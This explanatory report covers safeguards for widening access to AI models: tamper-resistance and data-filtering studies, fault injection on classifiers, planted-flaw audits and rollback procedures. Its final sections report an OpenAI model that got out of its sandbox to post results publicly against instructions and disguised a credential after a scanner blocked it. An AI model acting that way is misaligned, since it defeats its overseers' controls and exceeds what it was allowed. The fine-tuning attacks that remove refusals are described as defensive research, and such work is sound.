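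METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight. METR considered five of the urgent recommendations implemented and judged that the sixth, a request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, was only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them with METR.

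OpenAI would consider only those recommendations from the review that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says that it removed a comparison with an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, but that its conclusions did not change. The review therefore gives reasonable assurance that the retraining was competent, but it does not independently assess whether the result was safe enough.

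### How well refusals survive retraining

The most systematic test of refusals so far is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which applied nine kinds of modification to 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences against tampering. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For each pairing of model and modification, it used 40 trials to search for the most damaging settings.

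A result counted only if the modified model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. This condition matters because a model that looks very harmful by its compliance score may be too damaged to help anyone. When the team maximised harmfulness without the condition, Qwen3-8B's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%.

With the condition in place, the worst-case harmfulness of every model was still above 0.74. The added defences made little difference. The one that lowered the worst case most, by 0.12, also greatly reduced the model's ability. Before any attack, the protected model scored about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected version. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, but much less than hostile fine-tuning did.

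A weak test can make a defence look far better than it is. Hossain and colleagues first limited the attacker to 64 training steps and a small share of harmful data. Under those limits, a defence called Booster, tuned for that attack, reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength version of the same attack, the score was 0.82 or higher with every defence in this comparison. A developer who ran only the first test might have concluded that the weights were ready to publish.

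Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but preliminary tests of two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion, gave similar results. These results are good evidence that a developer can't rely on refusals once the weights are public. They don't show whether a model's help would make a real attack easier, because the benchmark only measures whether the model complies. Whether the release is dangerous depends on what the model can do once its refusals are removed, which OpenAI tried to measure for gpt-oss.

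### Keeping knowledge out of the model

Hossain and colleagues did not test data filtering. The main experiment on it is in *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), who trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered text and others on text without documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed every document flagged by a keyword list, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. A milder version used a classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the final phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

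O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with questions on biology that is related to biological threats but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gave 46% accuracy on the standard multiple-choice set, so they excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone and also used a format in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance in that second format.

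The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, more than ten times what the safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful topics.

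The team found no loss of general ability on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and knowledge outside biology. But they designed the filters to remove too much rather than too little, and they warn that this could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss. The models were also less capable than competing models of the same size, so a stronger model might lose useful abilities that these ones never had.

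The filtered models still did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so an attacker who connects such a model to a search engine could recover some of what the filter removed. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and a supplied passage. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model that lacks knowledge of a field may be worse at finding and using the right sources, as human novices are, but they knew of no direct test of this in large models. Filtering seems to work better at removing precise scientific knowledge than at preventing general tendencies such as producing toxic text.

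It is unclear how much protection 10,000 training steps provide. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single hostile training run of that length would cost about $50 in computing, and conclude that someone with the right data could undo the safeguard for less than $100. Their estimate is not a replication, and it assumes that the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* restores the lost knowledge, while O'Brien and colleagues describe the models as still resistant at that point. The computing is cheap either way, but O'Brien and colleagues argue that the data may be the real obstacle, noting that the biology material and its companion datasets cost over $200,000 to create. Truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble, but nobody has established how much of it an attacker would need.

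Two studies from 2026 extend this work without repeating the experiment. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual tokens from the training data rather than whole documents. For the largest model, this made learning medicine about 7,000 times less compute-efficient, compared with about 30 times for removing documents. The effect grew with model size. The filtered models were also ten times more resistant to hostile fine-tuning than a model treated with a leading unlearning method.

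Maiwald and colleagues obtained a less encouraging result with protein language models, which are trained on protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. This reduced performance on viral proteins, especially in the larger models, and barely affected performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored the lost performance. This cost the most for the largest model, between $47 and $79. The researchers already had the sequences they had removed, so data was not a bottleneck.

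OpenAI roughly halved the biology-related material in several of gpt-oss's pretraining datasets. When Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a similar OpenAI model trained without this reduction, they found no substantial effect on its biology scores. Filtering training data can therefore be anything from a strong safeguard to a step with little or no effect. A developer who cites filtering as a reason to open the weights needs to measure how much capability the filter removed, then estimate the cost of restoring it, including the cost of the data.

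### Whether an evaluation carries over to derivatives

Toh and Jain argue that a safety evaluation of an open-weight model does not carry over to its derivatives, the modified versions that other people make from it, because nobody has to test those versions before using them. Each derivative can be modified in turn, so the difference between what the evaluator tested and what people run grows with every generation. They conclude that evaluators should assess the whole downstream population of models.

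The argument holds for ordinary evaluations, which test a model with its safeguards intact. *Beyond the Binary* cites research that found standard evaluations often fail to detect a weakened safeguard, even when well-meaning users weakened it by accident.

A worst-case fine-tuning study partly answers the argument, because it evaluates a derivative that a skilled team has made as dangerous as it can. If that team cannot bring the model up to a threshold with a million dollars, a hobbyist using the same methods with a few hundred dollars is very unlikely to. One study can therefore cover many derivatives that nobody has made yet.

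But such a test covers only the derivatives that its budget, data and methods can produce. Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on one type of training. Casper and colleagues list several other kinds of modification, including merging and compression, that researchers have rarely tested against safeguards designed to resist tampering. Better training methods or new datasets may also appear after release, and an attacker can apply them to the old weights.

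The test budget should reflect the best-equipped group likely to publish its work, because typical attackers can download what that group releases. The group need not have bad intentions. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that carries out major retraining for its own purposes and releases the weights, a case that OpenAI's study did not cover. A developer that can't match such a group's resources should say so when it reports the result.

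### Checking every route to the model

An attacker can also avoid a safeguard without changing the model's weights, by using a service that lacks it. Suppose a company offers one model through its own chat application, a programming interface and a partner's cloud service. If the classifier is part of the chat application's software, it doesn't check requests sent through the programming interface. The cloud partner may run the model on its own servers with different filters, and the company may not see the logs.

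A decision to widen access should depend on the least protected route that the new users will be able to reach, because an average across these routes would be misleading. If a classifier blocks 99% of harmful requests on three of the four routes and doesn't run on the fourth, the average block rate is about 74%, but an attacker who knows about the fourth route can use it without the classifier blocking anything.

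The developer should start by listing every way a request can reach the model, including through old versions of the interface, test systems and copies held by partners. For each route, the developer should record which safeguards are supposed to run, who operates them and who can switch them off. It then has to confirm the list by testing, because the safeguards that actually run may differ from those in the configuration documents.

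To test whether a classifier can be bypassed or removed, testers can set it to block a harmless phrase that the model would normally answer, then send that phrase through every route to the model. If an answer comes back, the classifier isn't working on that route. Sending harmful requests is not enough, because the model may refuse them itself, and the tester then can't tell whether the classifier ran. To check monitoring, testers can send harmless requests that should trigger an alert and see whether one arrives. For identity checks, they can try to get in with an account that lacks approval.

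These checks show that a safeguard is present but not that it is equally strong everywhere. A partner might run an older classifier or a more permissive setting, so the developer should also repeat a sample of its bypass tests on each route. It needs to repeat the whole exercise when it adds a route or a partner changes its software.

A fine-tuning service needs additional tests because it lets customers change the model while the developer keeps the weights. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers used such a service to remove a closed model's refusals. Providers usually screen customers' training data, but Hossain and colleagues cite research showing that harmful training can pass this screening. The developer should therefore fine-tune test copies on harmless and hostile data, repeat its refusal tests on those copies, and check that the outer classifiers still screen them.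 The developer still hosts any model a customer alters, so it can shut that model down if it detects abuse.

A fine-tuning service can be a useful step before an open release. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using it this way would usually place few restrictions on the training data, to see realistic misuse while it can still respond. However, customers can use the service to remove safeguards during the trial, so the developer should limit it to customers it can identify. The developer should also run its own worst-case study first, because customers may not find in a few weeks what a determined attacker would find later.

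## Fault injection and what happens when a layer breaks

A safeguard can stop working without anyone attacking it. Servers run out of memory, updates introduce mistakes and networks lose messages. Before relying on a protective layer, a developer needs to know what the rest of the system does when that layer breaks. Engineers can find out through fault injection, which means breaking the layer on purpose and observing the result.

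### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. A fault is dormant until it produces an error and active once it does.

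A service might send every request to a classifier and wait up to 200 milliseconds for a verdict before passing the request to the main model. A memory leak on the classifier's server is a fault, and it may stay dormant while traffic is light. When traffic rises, the server slows and some requests reach the time limit without a verdict, which is an error.

Whether a harmful answer follows depends on the code that handles missing verdicts. A fail-open service passes the unchecked request to the model, while a fail-closed service refuses it. The fail-closed service also refuses harmless requests that time out, which is usually a milder failure.

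Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never become failures, so testers have to observe the whole system. The classifier's logs would contain the same timeouts whether the service was fail-open or fail-closed.

Programmers can create fail-open behaviour unintentionally. If the code that calls the classifier catches an error, logs it and carries on, the request goes through. OWASP, the software security nonprofit, added a category for mishandled exceptional conditions to its 2025 list of the ten main risks to web applications. Authgear's *OWASP Top 10 2025*, a beginner's guide, includes fail-open behaviour among the weaknesses in that category.

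### Testing a classifier that times out

The test begins with choosing which faults to inject. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes two standard methods that help with this. Hazard analysis identifies what could go wrong with a system and what the consequences would be. Failure mode and effect analysis identifies how each component could fail and what would follow.

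Engineers then have to specify each fault precisely enough to reproduce it. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025), which concerns car electronics, specifies faults by type, location and time. Several of its types of sensor fault have equivalents in a classifier:

- Delay: the verdict arrives too late.
- Packet loss: the verdict never arrives.
- Stuck-at: the classifier returns the same verdict for every request.
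- Drift: the scores gradually move away from their correct values.

The service can detect a late or missing verdict and refuse the request. It can't detect a classifier that is stuck on "harmless", because the verdicts arrive on time and look normal. A fail-closed rule protects only against faults the system can detect, so a test that covers only timeouts misses some of the most dangerous cases.

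Next, the testers trigger the fault under realistic load. A service that copes with one slow verdict may behave differently when thousands of requests are waiting and users keep resending them. Simplified test environments can hide such problems. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test that replaces an outside service with a stand-in that ignores rate limits. Testers could instead run a full copy of the service, replay typical traffic and delay the classifier's replies. They don't need dangerous requests, because they can set the classifier to block a harmless phrase, as in the test of different routes to the model.

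For each trial, the testers record whether the fault took effect, what the user received, whether staff got an alert and how long recovery took. The first check is easy to overlook, but without it a fault that stayed dormant looks like one that the system handled well. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) describes software that alters chosen bits in a graphics processor while a language model is running. The software counts the faults it has injected and compares the total with the number planned.

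Finally, the testers calculate the share of faults the system handled safely:

share handled safely = safe outcomes ÷ trials in which the fault took effect

Suppose testers send 10,000 requests, 1,000 of which contain the blocked phrase. The delay makes 30% of all requests time out, and the classifier works normally on the rest.

| | Fail-open service | Fail-closed service |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with the blocked phrase that timed out | 300 | 300 |
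| Of these, requests that reached the model | 300 | 0 |
| Share handled safely | 0% | 100% |
| Harmless requests refused because of the fault | 0 | 2,700 |

Dividing by all 1,000 requests with the blocked phrase would give the fail-open service a score of 70%, which is only the share of requests that didn't time out.

The 2,700 refusals are a safety concern as well as an inconvenience, because staff under pressure to restore the service may switch the classifier off, which removes the protection for everyone. The test should therefore continue until the service has recovered, and the staff who would handle a real outage should take part.

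A service also has options between passing everything and refusing everything. It could fall back on a simpler filter, or keep answering questions but stop the model from using tools. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a security system for AI agents that restricts access to tools in steps when it detects an attack, and restores access after a safe period. It was designed for attacks, but a developer could use the same approach when a safety check stops responding.

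### A deployment that crashes halfway

Faults can also occur while a developer is changing the system. Suppose a developer tightens a classifier's settings and the update software crashes partway through. The log might then list the new settings as active while the service still uses the old ones. Anyone who relied on the log would wrongly believe that the tighter settings were protecting users.

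*Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in software that updates a robot arm's capabilities. The software first gives a new version a short trial in live use, called a canary stage, and approves it only if it performs well. If the software crashes during the trial, the new version may stay in use even though the log contains no approval. Many web services accept this because running a half-finished update is usually better than being offline, but on a robot an unapproved version could cause unsafe movements.

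With the team's solution, audit-first rollback, the software always responds to an error by restoring the old version before it logs the outcome. The log entry is "rolled back" if the restoration succeeds and "failed" if it doesn't. A "failed" entry means that staff need to check the system by hand.

For comparison, the team built a fail-open version of the same software that differed only in its error handling, where it recorded a failure without restoring the old version. The researchers injected faults at 12 points and ran 50 trials of each system at each point, for a total of 1,200 trials. Four of the points were in the measurement of the new version's performance, four in the function that restores the old version, and four in the writing of the outcome to the log. A trial counted as a success if the final log entry matched the state of the system.

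| Location of the fault | Successes, audit-first | Successes, fail-open | Version left in use, audit-first | Version left in use, fail-open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance measurement | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 | Old | New |
| Restoration function | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 | New | New |
| Writing to the log | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 | Old | New |
| All 12 points | 600 of 600 | 200 of 600 | | |

Audit-first rollback added little delay. It finished within 335 milliseconds in 95% of trials, compared with 325 for the fail-open system and a target of 500.

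The difference between 100% and 33% does not show how much the method would help in practice. As Qin and colleagues acknowledge, the fail-open system's zeros follow from its design, which omits the step that brings the system back into line with the log. Its 200 successes are a coincidence, because it never calls the restoration function and so the faults in that function stayed dormant. The useful finding is that the audit-first software behaved as specified at all 12 points, including when the restoration itself failed.

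The test also measured whether the log was accurate, which is different from whether the system was safe. In the 200 audit-first trials with a faulty restoration function, the unapproved version stayed in use. These trials counted as successes because the log entry "failed" correctly indicated a problem. If success had meant returning to the old version, the audit-first system would have scored 400 out of 600 and the fail-open system zero. A developer updating a safety classifier needs both results, because an accurate log helps staff find the problem but doesn't protect anyone in the meantime.

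The team describes several limits. It ran every test in one process on one computer, without a real network connection. Every fault was an exception, an error signal that the software can catch and handle. If the operating system kills the process, the software can't respond, and staff have to compare the log with the system by hand. The team chose the faults from its own design instead of from records of real incidents, and it did not test any widely used deployment tools. It has designed a version for fleets of robots but has not built it.

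### How much a test without failures can show

A test with no unsafe outcomes still leaves room for a small failure rate. If each trial has an independent probability *p* of an unsafe outcome, the probability that *n* trials all end safely is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

FAR.AI used the rule of three for its jailbreak tests. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Testers need about 300 trials without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%. A single failure in *n* trials raises the upper limit on the rate from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

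The correct limit for audit-first rollback is 0.5%, because only 600 of the trials by Qin and colleagues used it. A limit of 0.25% would require 1,200 trials without a failure, and the other system failed 400 times.

Even 0.5% is too optimistic, because the 600 trials were not independent. Each injection point sends the software down a fixed path, so a correct program gives the same result every time. Repeating a trial 50 times can expose an occasional timing problem but otherwise adds little. Counting each injection point as one trial raises the limit to about 22%. That figure still assumes that the 12 points were a random sample of the faults the software will meet, but the researchers chose them deliberately.

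The limit also applies only to the kinds of fault that the testers injected. Krentsel and colleagues call the difference between test assumptions and real-world conditions the model gap, and argue that developers of systems in a changing environment can't generally prove they have closed it. A million safely handled timeouts would not show how the system handles a classifier stuck on "harmless". Once the system has safely handled a fault in a few hundred independent trials, testers will usually learn more by adding a new kind of fault than by repeating the old one.

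To estimate the risk in service, the developer also needs to know how often the fault occurs. If 1 in 1,000 harmful requests times out and at most 0.5% of those get through, timeouts let through at most 5 in every million harmful requests. The fault test supplies only the 0.5%, so the timeout rate has to come from monitoring, and it may change when the component moves to another tier.

### A broken stage that barely affected the overall results

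Some faults seriously impair a component without changing the results of the whole system. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, found one in BARBICAN, a gateway their research group built to screen text for prompt injection as it passes between language models and external tools. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read.

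BARBICAN's early stages settle the clear cases and send borderline ones to a small classifier, the arbitrator. The gateway normally blocks any input that is still unresolved after that. In a test with 25,000 prompts, half of them malicious, 7,453 reached the arbitrator.

The arbitrator had been receiving garbled text because of a setting meant for a different family of models. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş corrected the setting and repeated the test.

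| | With the fault | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrator's ability to separate attacks from harmless prompts (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.392 | 0.855 |
| Share of attacks the whole gateway blocked | 80.67% | 80.34% |
| Share of harmless prompts the whole gateway blocked | 4.16% | 4.16% |

The repair turned the arbitrator from a classifier that was worse than chance into a useful one, but the gateway blocked 41 fewer attacks. Almost 97% of the prompts that reached the arbitrator were attacks, and the gateway's rules allowed a "benign" verdict to release only 152 prompts, all of them attacks. No arbitrator could therefore have done better than one that always answered "malicious". The repaired version answered "benign" more often, so more attacks got through.

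A stronger classifier in the same position changed only 16 of the 25,000 decisions. The same classifier changed 1,015 decisions and improved both of the gateway's overall rates when it ran in an earlier stage, where it influenced which prompts went to the arbitrator.

A fault that makes no difference today can become serious when a developer changes the surrounding rules. The researchers also introduced the same fault into older versions of BARBICAN, in which the arbitrator could release thousands of harmless prompts. The share of harmless prompts blocked rose from 43% to 65%. Relaxing the rules for vetted users could make a previously harmless fault matter in the same way.

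Each layer therefore needs its own test, in which testers send it inputs with known answers and check its verdicts. Such a test would have exposed the arbitrator's fault immediately. The whole system also needs a test, because an accurate classifier is useless if its verdicts never affect the outcome. This test can also show whether different layers miss the same requests.

The most common test of a layer's contribution, switching it off and counting the additional mistakes, can be misleading. The result for BARBICAN depended on what the gateway did with the borderline prompts while the arbitrator was off:

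| Treatment of borderline prompts | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| The gateway allows them, subject to a later check (fail-open) | 674 |
| The gateway leaves them unresolved and blocks them by default (fail-closed) | 135 |
| The gateway treats them as malicious, its normal response when the arbitrator is unavailable | 12 |

The fail-open setting let through 673 additional attacks, even though the later check blocked most of the borderline prompts. The fail-closed setting also released more than a hundred attacks that the working gateway had blocked, which a developer would not have known from the description "fail-closed". This happened because a separate rule could still release prompts that had no verdict.

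Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined 19 layered defences. Evaluations of 16 of them removed or isolated components, but only one evaluation fully stated what happened to the affected inputs. Besides removing or isolating a layer, the researchers recommend holding its verdict at "malicious" and then at "benign" while leaving everything else unchanged. This test, the stuck-at fault from the classifier example, shows how many decisions the layer can influence.

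SAFEHARNESS has a similar limitation. One of its language-model checks runs on a prompt only after a simple pattern match has flagged it, so the check can't change whether the system records a detection. It can still rewrite the text before it reaches the agent.

The evidence from BARBICAN has weaknesses. The researchers studied their own system, and about four-fifths of the prompts came from the project's generator. On an independent set of prompts, the gateway caught only 31% of attacks. The exact figures are unlikely to apply to other systems, but one case is enough to show that stable overall results don't prove that every layer works.

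### Planting flaws to test the testers

Fault injection can also measure how good an audit is. Someone plants a flaw, asks auditors to examine the system without telling them what the flaw is, and counts how often they find it. The organiser knows the right answer, which is rarely true of an ordinary audit.

Anthropic used this design in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). It trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the systems that score models' answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three found it. The fourth, which could only prompt the model and had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

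Three successes in four attempts are too few to give a reliable detection rate, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. The evidence that access mattered is also only suggestive, because just one team had restricted access. But a developer who cites a planted-flaw audit should still report what access the auditors had and how often they found the flaw.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş compared automated checks by planting faults in a simulated layered filter built from public classifiers. They tested 42 configurations that they had not used to tune their own check, and introduced four faults into each, one at a time. They reversed the order of a classifier's scores, replaced most of the information in the scores with noise, changed the rules so that a "benign" verdict could never release anything, and shifted the classifier's threshold.

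They then tried three detection methods. One tested the classifier alone. Another compared the whole system's decisions with those of a known good version. The third, their own substitution check, replaced the classifier's verdicts with constant or random ones to see whether the real verdicts made a useful difference. The table totals the results across all 42 configurations.

| Planted fault | Testing the classifier alone | Comparing the whole system | Substitution check |
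|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed scores | 36 (86%) | 31 (74%) | 31 (74%) |
| Noisy scores | 36 (86%) | 32 (76%) | 29 (69%) |
| "Benign" verdicts never take effect | 0 | 20 (48%) | 42 (100%) |
| Shifted threshold | 0 | 15 (36%) | 8 (19%) |

Testing the classifier alone worked best for faults in the classifier's scores. It could not detect the changed rules, because the classifier was working correctly. Comparing the whole system worked best for finding a shifted threshold. The low detection rate there is partly harmless, since the shift made the system significantly worse in only 15 configurations. No method was best for every fault, which is a strong reason to use all three.

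A planted-flaw audit also needs some systems without a planted flaw. An auditor who reported a problem every time would find every flaw, and only the systems without one would reveal the false alarms. The planted flaws should also resemble those that could plausibly occur. A high detection rate for crude flaws is weak evidence that an auditor would catch subtle ones.

### What a fault test can justify when a component changes tier

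A fault test can support opening a hosted model to more people if it shows that the safeguards handle a specified list of faults at the load expected in the new tier. A public launch may push the classifier past its limits, and a test at the old level of traffic would not reveal this. If timeouts rise from 1 in 10,000 requests to 1 in 100, a fail-open service lets through 100 times as many unchecked requests, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

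The right response to a fault can also differ between tiers. A developer with a small group of vetted users might reasonably keep answering low-risk questions during a short outage, because it knows who the users are and can review their requests afterwards. The case for failing closed is stronger in a public tier, where users are harder to identify. The safest default for tool permissions is usually to withdraw access when the service that checks permissions stops responding.

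A failed fault test is a good reason to delay a wider release, or to narrow access if the component is already in use. The fix may be as simple as changing how the code handles a missing verdict, and the developer can then repeat the test. Fault tests of the developer's external classifiers and monitors are irrelevant to a decision to open the weights.

Fault tests reveal much less about attackers than about accidental faults. Accidental faults occur regardless of who sends a request, while an attacker can look for the conditions that cause one. If a fail-open classifier times out on 1 in 1,000 requests at random, an ordinary harmful request has a 0.1% chance of going unchecked. An attacker who discovers what makes the classifier slow may be able to cause a timeout almost every time. If the service fails closed, the attacker could use those timeouts only to disrupt it.

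Many attacks involve no breakdown. The classifier responds on time and the rest of the system follows its verdict, but the verdict is wrong because the attacker worded the request to mislead it. The National Academies note that redundancy and human oversight help in deterministic systems, but that systems with machine-learning components need new defences against adversarial attacks. A developer can combine fault and bypass tests by having specialists attack the system while a fault is active. This would show whether the fallback filter, which usually gets less attention than the main classifier, can protect the service during an outage.

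## What rollback and revocation can undo

Tests miss some failures, so a developer who widens access also needs a way to reverse the change. Rollback returns a system to an earlier version or a narrower tier, and revocation ends the access of a user, a group or everyone. Both affect only what happens afterwards, and what they cannot undo depends on the component.

### What can be reversed

| What the developer reverses | What changes | What remains |
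|---|---|---|
| A hosted model version | New requests go to the old version | Answers already given, and tasks that began on the new version |
| A user's permission | The account can't send requests | Anything the user saved or learned |
| A classifier setting | New requests meet the old setting | Harmful answers that got through under the new one |
| A downloaded file | Nothing on the recipient's computer | Every copy, and every copy of a copy |
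| An action by an agent | Sometimes the object itself, such as a public post | Whatever other people did in response |

Revocation can be incomplete even on the developer's own servers. An agent that started a task before its user lost permission may still hold working passwords for other services, so the developer has to close the account, end open sessions, and cancel those passwords.

Actions outside the developer's systems are harder to undo. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model was told to post its results only to the company's Slack workspace, but it got out of its sandbox and submitted them to the contest's public GitHub page. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method,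 and six later record entries cite it, including one from a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.7. The information was harmless, but a dangerous method could have spread in the same way.

Krentsel and colleagues propose limiting agents to reversible actions whenever nobody is available to settle an open question. An agent can work in an isolated copy of a system that staff can reset, or make changes through transactions, which a database can cancel as a whole. A person would have to approve any action that is irreversible or visible to outsiders. Visible actions need their own rule because closing the GitHub submission achieved little, even though the submission was technically reversible.

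### Why published weights cannot be recalled

A downloaded model runs without contacting its developer, so the developer can't switch it off and, as Toh and Jain point out, may not know about modified copies. A full recall would require finding every copy and getting each holder to delete it, and no holder could prove that they had kept no copies.

The developer has some partial remedies. It can take down its own files and ask download sites to remove copies and modified versions, which makes the model harder for new users to find. It can end the licence, which matters to companies and cloud services but not to criminals. It can also publish a safer replacement, and many ordinary users will switch, though an attacker has no reason to. If the download was gated, the developer has a list of recipients to contact.

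None of these remedies stops someone who keeps the file and intends harm. The developer can only reduce the damage in other ways, such as helping software maintainers fix the flaws the model can find. An open release therefore needs stronger evidence beforehand than a hosted one.

### Preparing a rollback

A rollback can fail for ordinary reasons. The team may have deleted the old version, or the old model may not work with the new classifier. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *The Alignment Flywheel*, set out a release procedure that deals with several of these problems. In their system, an agent proposes an action, a separate safety model scores it, and an enforcement layer allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Developers can address many newly found safety failures by updating the safety model and its settings, which leaves the agent unchanged. An update goes through four steps:

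1. The team packages the fix with the version it modifies, the failures that prompted it and the results of regression tests, which check that the fix hasn't damaged behaviour that was already acceptable. Someone with authority then signs the package cryptographically.
2. The system accepts the package only if the signature is valid and the package builds on a version from the approved upgrade path.
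3. A release manager opens a release record and sends the update to a small group, then a larger one, then everyone, adding measurements to the record at each stage.
4. If the measurements get worse, the manager records a rollback and instructs the servers to return to the previous allowed version.

In a rollback attack, someone tricks a server into installing an old version with a known weakness. A signature check can't prevent this, because the old version has a valid signature too. The developer therefore needs a current list of versions that are safe to return to, and has to remove any version in which testers find a serious flaw.

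In this procedure, the manager records the rollback and tells the servers to carry it out, but neither step proves that the servers did. Fault tests by Qin and colleagues showed how a log and a running system can come to differ. Malomgré and Simoens provide a way to check. Every response from the safety model includes its version number, which staff can read in live traffic after the rollback.

The procedure restores only the safety model and its settings. Malomgré and Simoens note that failures often emerge when components run different versions, so a developer who also updates the main model should store the weights, system prompt, classifiers, thresholds and tool permissions as one set, and test and restore them together. Otherwise the developer might restore an old model under a classifier that testers have tried only with the new one.

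Confidence that an old set is safe also depends on recent tests, because attackers may have found new jailbreaks since its release. Undoing an update also removes every fix in it, including the good ones. For a narrow problem, a temporary block is often better. The procedure lets the monitoring team add an emergency rule that blocks one kind of action while others prepare a reviewed fix.

The procedure doesn't specify how much worse the measurements have to get. A developer needs a trigger that staff can apply without debate, such as three confirmed harmful answers within an hour or a single severe one. The developer also has to name who can act on it. Malomgré and Simoens allow the release manager to be a person, a software agent or both, and they suggest human approval or a signature in high-risk settings. A sensible division lets software or the engineer on duty narrow access at once but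 requires a named senior person to widen it again, because widening access by mistake can expose users to the original failure, whereas a mistaken rollback usually interrupts service for some hours.

Krentsel and colleagues recommend testing containment and recovery before even a small group of users gets the new version. In a rehearsal, the staff who would handle a real incident restore the complete set on a copy of the service under realistic load, and someone times each step. They should practise saving evidence before the rollback, which may erase the conditions investigators need to reproduce the failure.

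The practical evidence for the Flywheel procedure concerns fixes more than rollbacks. In one simulation, 12 successive updates removed every flaw testers had found in a learned safety score, and all 783 sampled points that the updates were meant to leave alone kept an acceptable score. But the sample update Malomgré and Simoens print has an empty rollout plan field and a plain label, "regression-verified", in place of a cryptographic signature. The signing, staging and rollback steps are soundly designed but still need a trial in a working service.

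### Calculating exposure

Exposure is the number of harmful events that occur before a revocation takes effect:

exposure = harmful events per hour × (hours to detect + hours to decide + hours to revoke)

Suppose a faulty update to a hosted model causes 20 harmful events an hour. Staff take 6 hours to notice, 2 hours to decide and half an hour to revoke access. The exposure is 20 × 8.5, or 170 events. The table compares this with a case where the rate starts at 20 an hour and doubles every 3 hours, as it might when word of a jailbreak spreads.

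| Stage | Hours | Events at a constant rate | Events if the rate doubles every 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 6 | 120 | about 260 |
| Decide | 2 | 40 | about 203 |
| Revoke | 0.5 | 10 | about 67 |
| Total | 8.5 | 170 | about 530 |

If events occur at a constant rate, better monitoring helps most. Halving the detection time prevents 60 events, while halving the revocation time prevents only 5. If the rate is growing, delays at the end allow many more events, so an agreed trigger that removes the two-hour discussion prevents more of them.

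Releasing to a small group first reduces exposure by lowering the rate of events. If 5% of users have the new version, the rate in the example falls to one event an hour, and the total falls to 8.5 if staff notice the problem just as quickly. But they may take longer. If they react only after 20 events, detection takes 20 hours instead of one, and those 20 events happen whatever the group's size. After detection, the smaller group still reduces the number of events during the 2.5 hours of deciding and revoking from 50 to 2.5.

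The formula treats all events as equally serious, so a developer should calculate exposure separately for minor and severe harms. It also assumes that revocation eventually works, but for published weights the last term has no upper limit.

### OpenAI's pause of a long-horizon model

OpenAI's account, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model that was withdrawn and later returned to use. The model was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved the well-known Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. A limited number of staff were using it under monitoring when it began to act in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not covered.

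The GitHub submission was one trigger for the pause. In another incident, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked it for using a credential, so the model disguised the credential. OpenAI's controls mostly checked one action at a time, so they could miss a series of actions that led to a forbidden result even though each looked acceptable alone. This weakness had mattered less with earlier models, which usually stopped when they met a restriction.

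OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user, and made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

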